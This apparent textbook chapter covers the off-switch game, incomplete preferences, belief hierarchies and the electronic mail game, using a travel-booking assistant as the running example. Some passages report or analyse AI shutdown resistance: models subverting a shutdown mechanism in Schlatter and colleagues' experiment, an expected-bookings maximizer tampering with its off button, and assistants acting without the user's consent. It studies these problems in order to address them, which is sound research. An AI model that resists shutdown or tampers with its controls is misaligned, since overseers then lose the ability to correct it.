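An assistant that wants what the person wants therefore never does worse by deferring to her, and it does strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose Ana holds a plane ticket and the assistant proposes to exchange it for a train ticket. Under the original numbers, U is 6 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Exchanging the ticket immediately is worth 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4, while deferring is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Deferring gains 3.2, the same as the value of the question, because the off switch lets Ana answer it.

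The incentive to defer therefore also shrinks as the assistant learns. Once it is 99 percent sure that Ana likes trains, deferring gains her only 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. If she loses more than that from the interruption, the assistant will exchange the ticket without asking.

### When the person makes mistakes

A person who sometimes presses the wrong button makes deferring less attractive. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 9 − 2 = 7, and deferring to a person who never errs is worth 9. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

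0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. For Ana's ticket exchange, where the assistant is much less sure, the limit is 47 percent. As the assistant becomes certain that an action is good, the limit falls to zero, so a fully certain assistant would never defer to a person who makes any mistakes.

People are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. Benavoli and colleagues model this by adding normally distributed noise to the person's utility for each option. In the example above, with a standard deviation of 5, she would wrongly block the good action 8 percent of the time and allow the harmful one 0.2 percent of the time, so deferring is worth about 8.3. With a standard deviation of 10, deferring is worth about 6.7, and the assistant should act alone.

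Their version of the game also includes how the assistant learns what the person wants. The person first sends the assistant a set of comparisons between options, and the assistant uses these to form a probability distribution over her utility function before it chooses. They prove that deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the assistant is uncertain, and never optimal if she is error-prone and the assistant is certain. If she is error-prone and the assistant is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers, as it does above. They also show that the person has no reason to send misleading comparisons as long as her errors aren't random, because she and the assistant have the same goal.

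Messages may also burden the person. In that case an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person, because her reply would take time and tell it nothing. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalize the assistant for asking. Because comparisons do not determine the scale of utility, the researchers have to express this burden relative to the utility of the status quo. The scaling problem therefore affects the off-switch game too.

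In 1,000 simulated games, Benavoli and colleagues gave the assistant 30 noisy comparisons and tested four ways of learning from them. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to the person. Assistants that used any of three approximations to the full distribution over utility functions sometimes did, with little difference among the three. The researchers advise against building AI systems on models that do not represent their own uncertainty.

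The simulation confirms the theorem, but it could hardly have done otherwise, because an assistant with a single estimate has no uncertainty about what the person wants for the person to resolve. The claim that an assistant that does not defer will disable its off switch is also an interpretation. Many programs act without asking and can still be switched off, and a designer can require confirmation whatever the assistant calculates. The advice about uncertainty is sound for an assistant whose deference depends entirely on its own expected-utility calculation.

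Apparent errors in a person's choices may also come from incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a person who must choose between options she cannot rank may answer differently each time and so appear irrational.

### When the assistant knows more than the person

The inequality also assumes that Ana knows everything she needs to judge the action. Suppose the assistant wants to exchange her plane ticket as before, but half the time there is a strike at the airport that only the assistant knows about. Without a strike, the exchange is still worth 6 or −8. With a strike, the plane won't leave, so the exchange is worth 10 if she likes trains and 2 even if she doesn't. The assistant can ask "Shall I exchange it?" but cannot explain why.

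If the assistant always asks, an Ana who likes trains accepts and gains 8 on average. An Ana who dislikes them refuses, because for her the exchange averages (2 − 8)/2 = −3. Always asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The assistant does better to exchange the ticket without asking when there is a strike and ask only when there isn't. This is worth 6.8 with a strike and 3.6 without, or 5.2 on average. The best arrangement for both of them therefore has the assistant sometimes act without Ana's consent, even though she is perfectly rational and it is uncertain what she wants.

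Garber and colleagues (2024) study such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even an assistant serving a perfectly rational person may avoid shutdown in optimal play. In the example, letting the assistant mention the strike would solve the problem, because always asking would then also be worth 5.2. Garber and colleagues show that more communication never lowers the best payoff the two can reach, but that a limited channel can make the optimal assistant defer less than it would with no channel. A designer who wants deference for its own sake therefore can't rely on adding a few messages to get it.

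### When the prior is wrong

All these calculations use the assistant's own beliefs about what the person wants. In the example with the harmful action, the assistant assigned a probability of 0.1 to the action being worth −20. If a programming mistake reduces this to 0.001, the assistant stops deferring when the person's error rate reaches 0.2 percent instead of 18 percent. Suppose she makes mistakes 5 percent of the time and tries to stop the action. By Bayes' rule, the assistant still considers the action 98 percent likely to be good, so it concludes that she is probably mistaken. If the programming mistake reduces the probability to zero, nothing she does can convince the assistant that the action is harmful.

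Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), using scenarios in which an error in the assistant's model of possible rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The objection is serious because people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, and the same mistake may remove the assistant's reason to let people use it. Benavoli and colleagues also concede that their assumption of a prior known to both players is unlikely to hold in practice.

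One reply is to use a broad prior that gives some probability to every way the action could be harmful. This helps, but the designer has to include harms nobody has thought of, and if each has a very small probability, the assistant will still overrule a person who makes occasional mistakes. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) instead studies how a robot might detect that its model of the person is wrong, and suggests that it should err on the side of obedience. For instance, if Ana keeps cancelling bookings that the assistant was sure she would like, it should suspect an error in its model before concluding that she is mistaken. This works for repeated small decisions, where evidence can accumulate, but not for a single irreversible one.

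Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* makes a similar proposal within utility theory, giving the person's shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of progress on the task can outweigh it. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom. The assistant would also have to learn that whether Ana wants it to shut down depends on what she has just told it. According to the paper, this is hard to learn from preference data.

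Current systems provide little evidence for or against the theory, but they do show that the problem is real. The same paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

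## Preferences that leave some options unranked

So far the assistant has assumed that Ana's ranking is complete, even when it did not know what the ranking was. But her ranking may have a gap, like the one between the plane and a night train in the first section. Suppose she has taken both many times and still finds neither better, but does not find them equally good either.

### The small-improvement test

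An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley (2023) calls a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option and checking whether the agent now prefers it. An agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. If an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not create one, and in that case the agent has a preferential gap.

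The assistant can add a free breakfast to Ana's night train, and she prefers the train with breakfast to the train without it. If the train without breakfast and the plane were equally good, the train with breakfast would have to be better than the plane. If Ana still cannot rank the train with breakfast against the plane, then the train without breakfast and the plane were not equally good.

The test rules out indifference but does not prove a gap. If Ana had never taken a night train, she might be unsure how much she would like it, and breakfast would not remove that doubt. One trip would, whereas a gap would remain even if she knew exactly what each option was like.

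Ana might also be unable to notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has one utility function but can rank two options only if their utilities differ by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the plain train is worth 5, the plane 5.5 and the train with breakfast 6.2. Ana can then rank the two trains against each other, but she can't rank either against the plane. A big enough improvement to the train would make her prefer it to the plane, whereas options with a true gap between them in her preferences can stay unranked even after quite large improvements to one of them.

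A single choice reveals little, because Ana has to travel somehow and may toss a coin whether she is indifferent or has a gap.

### A set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. A set of utility functions can. Robert Aumann began this line of work in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the standard theorem. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M,

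L ⪯ M if and only if EU_u(L) ≤ EU_u(M) for every u in U

The theorem covers every compact set of outcomes, including every finite set. If U contains a single function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If two functions in U rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, the agent leaves the pair unranked.

Suppose Ana has one utility function for comfort and another for speed:

| | Comfort | Speed |
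|---|---|---|
| Night train | 8 | 3 |
| Night train with breakfast | 9 | 3 |
| Plane | 4 | 9 |
| Express train | 7 | 7 |
| Coach | 5 | 5 |

Breakfast makes the night train more comfortable without changing its speed, so the night train with breakfast is better than the one without. Both versions are more comfortable than the plane but slower, so Ana cannot rank either against the plane.

Ana can rank some gambles even though she cannot rank their prizes. A coin toss between the plain night train and the plane has an expected utility of 6 for comfort and 6 for speed. The express train is better than this gamble, although she cannot rank the express train against either prize.

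The set has no weights, unlike the probability distribution over utility functions in the previous section. The assistant averaged over two hypotheses in that section because only one of them was true of Ana, whereas comfort and speed both matter to her.

The assistant may also book for Ana and a companion. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies groups whose members leave some options unranked. If Ana's companion prefers the plane and Ana has no ranking, the usual Pareto principle does not apply, because they do not both consider the plane at least as good as the night train. But they agree that the night train is not at least as good as the plane, and Kurata and Nakamura propose that the group's preferences should respect this kind of agreement too. This principle holds exactly when, for every way of picking one utility function per member,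 the group's set of utility functions contains a weighted sum of the picked functions, up to a constant. The result assumes that all the members' utility functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way.

### Checking a preference

To compare two lotteries, a program calculates their expected utilities under each function in the set. With k functions and n outcomes, this takes about k·n multiplications per lottery. If the set also includes every weighted average of the k functions, the program can ignore the averages, because a lottery that is at least as good as another under all k functions is also at least as good under any weighted average of them.

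The set of utility functions may be too large to list. Suppose the designer knows only a lower and an upper limit for each of 20 numbers in Ana's utility function. Choosing one limit for each number gives 2²⁰, or about a million, extreme cases. Instead of trying them all, the program can search for the utility function that makes EU(L) − EU(M) smallest. This search is a linear program with 40 constraints, which a computer solves quickly. If the smallest difference is zero or more, L is at least as good as M.

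The designer may instead have a list of comparisons that Ana has made. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, considers the set of all utility functions that respect such a list. To check whether one option is at least as good as another, Aryal uses an integer programming problem that may be NP-hard in some cases. For two options without gambles, however, Aryal's results imply that one is at least as good as the other exactly when a chain of listed comparisons connects them, and a program can find such a chain quickly. Computation time becomes a serious problem when the options are combinations of many attributes, as with unranked outcomes in CP-nets.

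### Choosing between unranked options

An agent whose preferences leave some options unranked needs a further rule for choosing, because those preferences may not single out one option. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules that narrow the choice. Maximality keeps every option that no other available option beats. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one of the utility functions that represent the agent's preferences.

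If the express train is full and the night train has no breakfast, maximality keeps the night train, the plane and the coach. It keeps the coach because the coach is faster than the night train and more comfortable than the plane. E-admissibility rules out the coach, which seems right, since Ana could get more speed and more comfort on average by tossing a coin between the night train and the plane.

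But e-admissibility depends on how the designer writes down the set. If the express train has seats and the set contains only comfort and speed, the rule drops the express as well, because it is best on neither. If the set also includes weighted averages of the two, the express is best whenever comfort has a weight between 0.4 and 0.8. Both sets represent the same preferences, so a designer who uses this rule should include the averages.

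Either rule can leave several options. The assistant could give each one a single number, but that would produce a complete ranking. Averaging the scores with fixed, equal weights gives the night train 5.5 and the plane 6.5. Comparing their lowest scores, 3 and 4, also favours the plane, but this method depends on the units in which comfort and speed are measured as well. To choose without ranking the options, the assistant can pick at random, ask Ana to choose, or keep the ticket she already has unless another is better. These methods run into difficulties when she faces several choices in a row.

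### The money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against incomplete preferences, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book on such arguments. With Ana, it goes as follows:

1. She holds a ticket for the night train with breakfast. A trader offers her a plane ticket for it. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. The trader offers her a plain night train ticket for the plane ticket. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again.
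3. She now has the night train without breakfast, which is worse than the ticket she started with.

When Ana's preferences formed a cycle, she preferred every swap, but here her preferences only permit the swaps, so she can avoid the loss by refusing either one. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Under this policy, once Ana has given up the train with breakfast for the plane ticket, she may keep the plane ticket but may not swap it for the train without breakfast.

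Thornley argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy could force a bad choice only if B were worse than A and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

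In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that Ana has no reason to refuse the plain train once she holds the plane ticket, because the train with breakfast is gone and nothing still available is better than the plain train. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still ahead should matter. The objection is serious if the question is what rationality requires, but Thornley asks what advanced artificial agents will do, and a program can easily keep a list of the offers it has refused.

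AI safety researchers have often claimed that any agent that does not maximize expected utility will follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley replies that none of the theorems they cite implies this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about such strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

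Once Ana has given up the breakfast, she acts as if the plane were better than the plain train, so the policy may seem to complete her preferences. One objection in the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, a post about this dispute, is that the gaps in an agent's preferences will fill up over time in this way. Thornley grants that this can happen, but only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen.

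If each refusal applies to only one journey, the policy constrains Ana's choices within each sequence of offers but need not give her a complete ranking. In May, she may give up the train with breakfast for the plane. In June, when the train has no breakfast, she may choose it over the plane. In a complete ranking that fitted both choices, the plain train would have to be at least as high as the train with breakfast, but she always prefers the train with breakfast.

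### Wentworth's argument for completing preferences

John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that has either an anchovy or a mushroom pizza and won't trade it for the other. He modelled such an agent as a committee in which every member can veto a trade. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell withdraw the argument and conclude that incomplete preferences lead to a strategy that is worse by the agent's own standards.

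Suppose Ana holds a plain night train ticket. She can swap it for a plane ticket, and then swap that for the night train with breakfast. Under the veto rule she refuses the first swap, because the plane is less comfortable, and so never gets the breakfast. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes between avoiding money pumps, which Ana does, and never passing up a sure gain, which she fails to do. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the committee members would do better to agree in advance to accept some trades, and that such agreements complete the agent's preferences.

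Thornley replies that the veto rule causes the problem. An agent that looks ahead can accept the first swap because it sees that the plane leads to the breakfast. The rule that does this, which Thornley calls the Caprice rule, also avoids the original money pump. An agent that cannot look ahead will miss the breakfast, but it will not know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

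Wentworth answers that real agents may look ahead and still not know which trades will be available, and that small decision trees are poor models of the world. Thornley extends the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose the breakfast offer will come with probability 0.5. Accepting the plane then gives an expected 6.5 for comfort and 6 for speed, while keeping the night train gives 8 and 3. Neither choice is a mistake, because neither is better than the other. If the probability is 0.8 or more, accepting is better and the rule requires it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen (2023) has since formalized a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

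Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger when a far-sighted designer, or a training process, fixes a short-sighted agent's choices in advance, but even then it needs a further assumption. Suppose that half the time people who choose the plane can later upgrade to the train with breakfast, and half the time people who choose the train can later upgrade to a better flight. If the agent picks the train with probability p, it misses an upgrade with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the chances of these upgrades are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, always picking the plane reduces the probability of missing one to 0.4. But it also changes how often Ana ends up on a train and how often on a plane, and she does not rank the two.

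Wentworth also observes that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between leaving its preferences incomplete and completing them. This seems right, because an agent that scores comfort and speed with fixed positive weights never picks an option that the incomplete preferences rank below another available one, so it loses nothing by their standards. Avoiding losses therefore does not require an agent to complete its preferences, but gives it no reason to keep them incomplete.

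### Agents with gaps by design

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects completeness as a norm for both people and machines. It notes that many decision theorists require only that preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent ranking, not that anyone should extend them. Some values may have no common scale, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom. Experiments also indicate that people's preferences are incomplete. An AI system that filled the gaps might steer people towards careers or forms of society over which they had formed no preference. This is a good case for permitting gaps, but it does not show that a capable system would keep them.

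Thornley wants to use preference gaps to solve the shutdown problem. Benavoli and colleagues report that Thornley proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley proposes that the agent rank histories with the same shutdown time, so that it still does its work well, but leave histories with different shutdown times unranked.

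Suppose a booking agent can make five good bookings if it shuts down at noon and ten if it shuts down in the evening, and the two shutdown times are equally likely. Tampering with the shutdown button would lose it one booking in either case but reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 10 percent. An agent that maximizes expected bookings tampers, because doing so raises the expected number from 7.5 to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5. An agent of Thornley's kind prefers five bookings to four if it shuts down at noon, and ten to nine if it shuts down in the evening. If it compares its plans separately for each shutdown time, it does not tamper. Without such a rule, leaving options unranked is not enough to prevent tampering, because the agent may pick any unranked option, including tampering.

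Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the proposal from shutdown to any change of instructions. An assistant that adds up rewards across tasks has a reason to talk Ana into asking for easy trips. To avoid this, they suggest the assistant should have complete preferences only between histories in which it receives the same instructions at the same times. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale, and Thornley grants that standard training methods might also hinder it.

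Thornley raises the most serious objection, which is that the agent has no clear reason to protect the gaps that keep it safe. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to prevent a reversal of that preference, because afterwards it would choose y. If it has a gap between x and y, acquiring a preference for x leads to no choice that it now considers worse. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that new preferences would lead to bad choices between other options, but was not convinced by a short version of it. Designers could also train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences, though Thornley would not want to rely on this.

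### When comparisons force a choice

An assistant that learns from Ana also has to recognize which options she leaves unranked, but the usual training data doesn't show this. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues criticize developers for making people pick one of two answers even when they can't rank them. In their model, a person makes each forced choice by weighting her utility functions, and the weights vary slightly from one choice to the next.

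Suppose Ana gives comfort a weight w and speed a weight 1 − w, and w is normally distributed with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the plain night train over the plane only if

8w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w)

which requires w to be above 0.6. This happens about 16 percent of the time. If one option were better for both comfort and speed, she would pick it every time, so her apparent errors occur only where there is a trade-off.

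An assistant that assumes Ana has a single utility function will conclude that she prefers the plane and that she makes mistakes. If it is certain of this, it will never defer to her in the off-switch game, even though she is perfectly rational.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options, and learning several utility functions from the answers. In a simulation with 100 choices, their learner recovered two hidden utility functions, though only up to changes that preserve the order of the options. They then replace each payoff in the off-switch game with a list of utilities, and prove that acting alone or doing nothing is never better than deferring to a rational person.

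This guarantee does not always make the assistant ask before acting. Suppose Ana holds a plane ticket, and the assistant, which knows both of her utility functions, can either propose the plain night train or exchange the ticket without asking. The plane gives her 4 for comfort and 9 for speed, and the train gives her 8 and 3, so neither is better. In the model she accepts a proposal only if it is better, so if the assistant asks, she keeps the plane. The assistant's two options are therefore unranked, and it may exchange her ticket unless the designer adds a rule that it must ask whenever its options are unranked.

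## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

An assistant that waits for Ana to object has to interpret her silence. Suppose again that Ana either likes trains (the train is worth 10 to her and the plane 4) or dislikes them (0 and 8), and that she counts the effort of writing to the assistant as a loss of 1. She thinks the assistant is 90 percent likely to book a train if she says nothing. If she likes trains, a message would gain her only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average, so she stays silent. If she dislikes them, it would gain her 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so she writes. Her silence therefore means that she likes trains.

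Now suppose she thinks the assistant is 90 percent likely to book a plane. Sending a message gains her 5.4 if she likes trains and 0.8 if she dislikes them, so her silence means she dislikes trains.

The assistant can interpret her silence only if it has a belief about what she expects it to do. What she expects depends on what she thinks it believes about her tastes and how she thinks it will interpret her silence. The economist John Harsanyi called this the "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" (quoted in Pintér, 2018, *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*).

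### Building the hierarchy

Let Θ be the set of basic facts that the agents may be uncertain about. Here there are two: Ana likes trains, or she dislikes them. For any set X, let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over X. For two agents, Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, defines a sequence of spaces:

X₀ = Θ
X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀)
X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁)

and so on. Each space adds one more level of the other agent's beliefs to the one before. An agent's first-order belief δ₁ is a distribution over X₀, the facts. Its second-order belief δ₂ is a distribution over X₁, which covers the facts and the other agent's first-order belief. In general, δₖ is a distribution over Xₖ₋₁. The whole sequence δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … is the agent's belief hierarchy.

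The levels soon become hard to write down. With two possible facts, δ₁ is one number, the probability that Ana likes trains. But δ₂ is a distribution over pairs of a fact and a number between 0 and 1, and in general no finite list of numbers describes it.

Each level also covers everything the previous level covered. A hierarchy is coherent if consecutive levels agree on what they share, meaning that for every k ≥ 2, the marginal of δₖ over what level k − 1 covers is δₖ₋₁. Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.8 to Ana liking trains in its first-order belief. In its second-order belief, it assigns 0.5 to "she likes trains and expects a train" and 0.2 to "she likes trains and expects a plane". These add up to 0.7 instead of 0.8, so the hierarchy is incoherent.

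### Types

Harsanyi proposed in 1967 to replace the hierarchy with a type. A type is a label, and each type has a probability distribution over the facts and the other agents' types. In the following table, Ana has one type for each taste, and the assistant is either confident or doubtful that she likes trains. The entries are the probabilities of the four combinations.

| | Assistant confident | Assistant doubtful |
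|---|---|---|
| Ana likes trains | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ana dislikes trains | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each agent knows its own type. To find its belief about the other's type, we divide the entries in its row or column by their total. We can then work out the levels one at a time:

1. The confident assistant gives probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to Ana liking trains, and the doubtful one gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If Ana says nothing, the confident assistant books a train and the doubtful one a plane.
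2. If Ana likes trains, she gives probability 2/3 to the assistant's number being 0.8 and 1/3 to its being 0.4. If she dislikes trains, these probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4.
3. The confident assistant gives probability 0.8 to Ana liking trains and holding the beliefs 2/3 and 1/3, and 0.2 to her disliking trains and holding the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4.

Every higher level of belief follows from the same fractions, so a table with four entries determines an infinite hierarchy of beliefs for each type. The hierarchies are coherent because every level comes from the same distribution over types.

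### Whether every hierarchy has a type

A designer who works with types excludes no coherent hierarchy of beliefs if the set of facts is compact. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved this in 1985, as Heifetz and Samet (1999) explain in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*. Under this condition, each coherent hierarchy extends in exactly one way to a probability distribution over the facts and the other agents' coherent hierarchies, so it can serve as a type. Together these types form the universal type space. Every other type space with the same facts and agents maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs.

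In 1993, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved a similar result for sets of facts that are Polish spaces, such as the real numbers, which are not compact. Lopez-Wild's theorem also uses Polish spaces, but it requires that a program can compute the distances between points. Brandenburger and Dekel's proof, which Oyama sets out, uses a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov to combine a coherent sequence of distributions over more and more variables into a single distribution over all of them. This turns a coherent hierarchy into a belief about the facts and the other agent's hierarchy.

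But a coherent agent may still suspect that the other agent is incoherent, and an incoherent hierarchy does not correspond to a single belief. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore keep only the hierarchies of coherent agents that are certain the other is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The set of these hierarchies, T*, matches Δ(Θ × T*) one to one, and the match is continuous in both directions. Each type therefore corresponds to exactly one belief about the facts and the other agent's type, and all such beliefs are covered.

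Heifetz and Samet showed that the result can fail when the set of facts has events with probabilities but no suitable notion of closeness. Their example uses a sequence of sets of numbers between 0 and 1, each contained in the one before. Every set is spread so thoroughly over the interval that a random number can be treated as lying in it, yet no number lies in all of them. For any n, an agent can consistently believe that the same random number appears n times, first in the first set, then in the second, and so on. No belief can cover all the appearances at once, because the number would have to lie in every set. They encode such sequences as levels of certainty (one agent is certain of s₁, and certain that the other is certain of s₂, and so on), and the resulting hierarchy is coherent but matches no type.

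Pintér claims that every hierarchy of this general kind is a type, and objects that the example treats infinite products as equal when their factors are in different orders. The objection seems weak, because reordering the factors does not change which probabilities one can assign to them. Heifetz and Samet had proved earlier that a universal type space exists even in the general case, though it need not contain every coherent hierarchy. None of this affects Ana's assistant, because a finite set of facts and the set of all delays from 0 to 180 minutes are each compact and Polish.

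### The common prior

In Harsanyi's approach, a type space needs only a belief for each type. In the table of types above, all these beliefs also come from a single distribution, the common prior, by updating on each agent's own type. This restricts which beliefs can occur together, so given Ana's fractions and the confident assistant's 0.8, the doubtful assistant's probability must be 0.4.

Suppose it is 0.7 instead, and the other beliefs stay the same. Then no common prior fits these beliefs, and both sides would accept the following bet. Each entry is the number of dollars the assistant pays Ana, and a minus sign means that she pays the assistant.

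| | Assistant confident | Assistant doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Ana likes trains | 2 | −3 |
| Ana dislikes trains | −10 | 6 |

Ana expects to gain $0.33 if she likes trains and $2 if she dislikes them. The confident assistant expects to gain $0.40 and the doubtful one $0.30. All four types expect a profit, although the bet only moves money from one side to the other. With the original probability of 0.4, the doubtful assistant would expect to lose $2.40 and would refuse.

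According to Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Stephen Morris proved that a finite type space has a common prior giving every type a positive probability if and only if there is no acceptable bet, meaning one from which no type expects a loss and at least one type expects a gain. Such a prior rules out acceptable bets because everybody's expected gains, averaged using the prior, must total zero, so no type can expect a gain unless another expects a loss. Lehrer and Samet (2012), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, likewise distinguish consistency described as a property of beliefs from consistency described as the impossibility of certain trades.

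The common prior assumption is attractive because, under it, every disagreement comes from a difference in information. The main objection is that there may never have been a time when the agents shared the prior. Two card players share one before the deal, but Ana never went through a stage when she didn't know whether she likes trains. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, consider such cases common and treat the earlier stage in them as a hypothetical device for describing the agents' current beliefs.

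Hellman and Pintér argue that in infinite type spaces, no distribution or set of distributions that the players share can show whether their beliefs are consistent, in the sense that no acceptable bet exists between them. They construct two examples in which the two players have exactly the same set of priors in common, yet an acceptable bet exists in only one. They propose to speak of "consistency of beliefs" instead of a common prior, and present this as a contribution to a debate that Robert Aumann and Faruk Gul began in 1998.

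Two programs by the same developer can have a common prior, because the developer can install the same one in both. For Ana and her assistant, a common prior is an extra assumption, which a designer can avoid by storing each type's beliefs separately. The drawback is that a third party could then arrange bets between the two and charge both a fee.

### The electronic mail game

Nothing so far requires an agent to consider more than a few levels of beliefs about beliefs. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which no finite number of levels is enough.

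Suppose Ana and Ben would like to meet at a mountain hotel, which is open with probability 0.5. If it is open, going together is worth 4 to each of them and going alone is worth −6. If it is closed, going together is worth −4 to each and going alone is worth −14. Staying at home is always worth 0. Ana's assistant finds out whether the hotel is open and, if it is, automatically sends a message to Ben's assistant. Each assistant automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, and each message gets lost with probability 0.1. When a message is lost, the exchange ends and each assistant decides whether to book.

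If both assistants could be certain that the hotel was open, certain that the other was certain, and so on without end, the fact would be common knowledge. Both could then book and get 4. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, and when the hotel is open the assistants send ten messages on average. Yet if both are rational, they never book, as the following steps show:

1. If the hotel is closed, Ana's assistant does not book, because going is worse than staying at home whatever Ben does.
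2. Suppose Ben's assistant has received no message. Either the hotel is closed (probability 0.5) or it is open and the message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The probability that it is closed is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, so Ben's assistant does not book.
3. Suppose Ana's assistant has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either its own message got lost (0.1) or the confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that its own message got lost is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. In that case Ben's assistant has received nothing and does not book. Booking is therefore worth at most 0.474 × 4 − 0.526 × 6 = −1.26, and Ana's assistant does not book.
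4. Suppose Ben's assistant has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, the probability that its confirmation got lost is 0.526. Ana's assistant is then in the situation of step 3 and does not book, so Ben's assistant does not book either.

The argument repeats for every number of messages. With message loss ε, the probability in step 3 is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half however small ε is. An assistant needs to be 60 percent sure that the other will book, so it never books. This result depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for going alone were 2 instead of 6, the expected payoff from booking in step 3 could be as high as 0.84, and the argument would fail at that step.

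The confirmations prevent the assistants from coordinating. If the system allowed only the first message, Ana's assistant could book whenever the hotel was open and Ben's whenever the message arrived. Ana's assistant would then expect a payoff of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, so neither would have a reason to deviate. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a variant in which a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if few enough messages get lost. For example, if the hotel notified both assistants separately, an assistant that received the notice would be 90 percent sure that the other had too, and both could book.

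### Cutting the hierarchy off

Weinstein and Yildiz show that the electronic mail game can also push the players the other way. If we replace the closed hotel with one so good that going is worth 12 together and 2 alone, Ana's assistant books in step 1, and the same kind of chain makes both assistants book after any number of messages. This version needs a higher rate of message loss, because an assistant must be at least 60 percent sure that the other will book. Weinstein and Yildiz use a rate of one half, which raises the probability that an unanswered message was lost from 0.526 to 0.667. The original chain also works at that rate.

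Suppose an observer knows that both assistants are certain that the hotel is an ordinary open one, certain that the other is certain, and so on for 20 levels. The observer still cannot tell whether this is the version in which they never book or the one in which they always do, because that depends on a belief, somewhere beyond level 20, about a closed hotel or an exceptionally good one.

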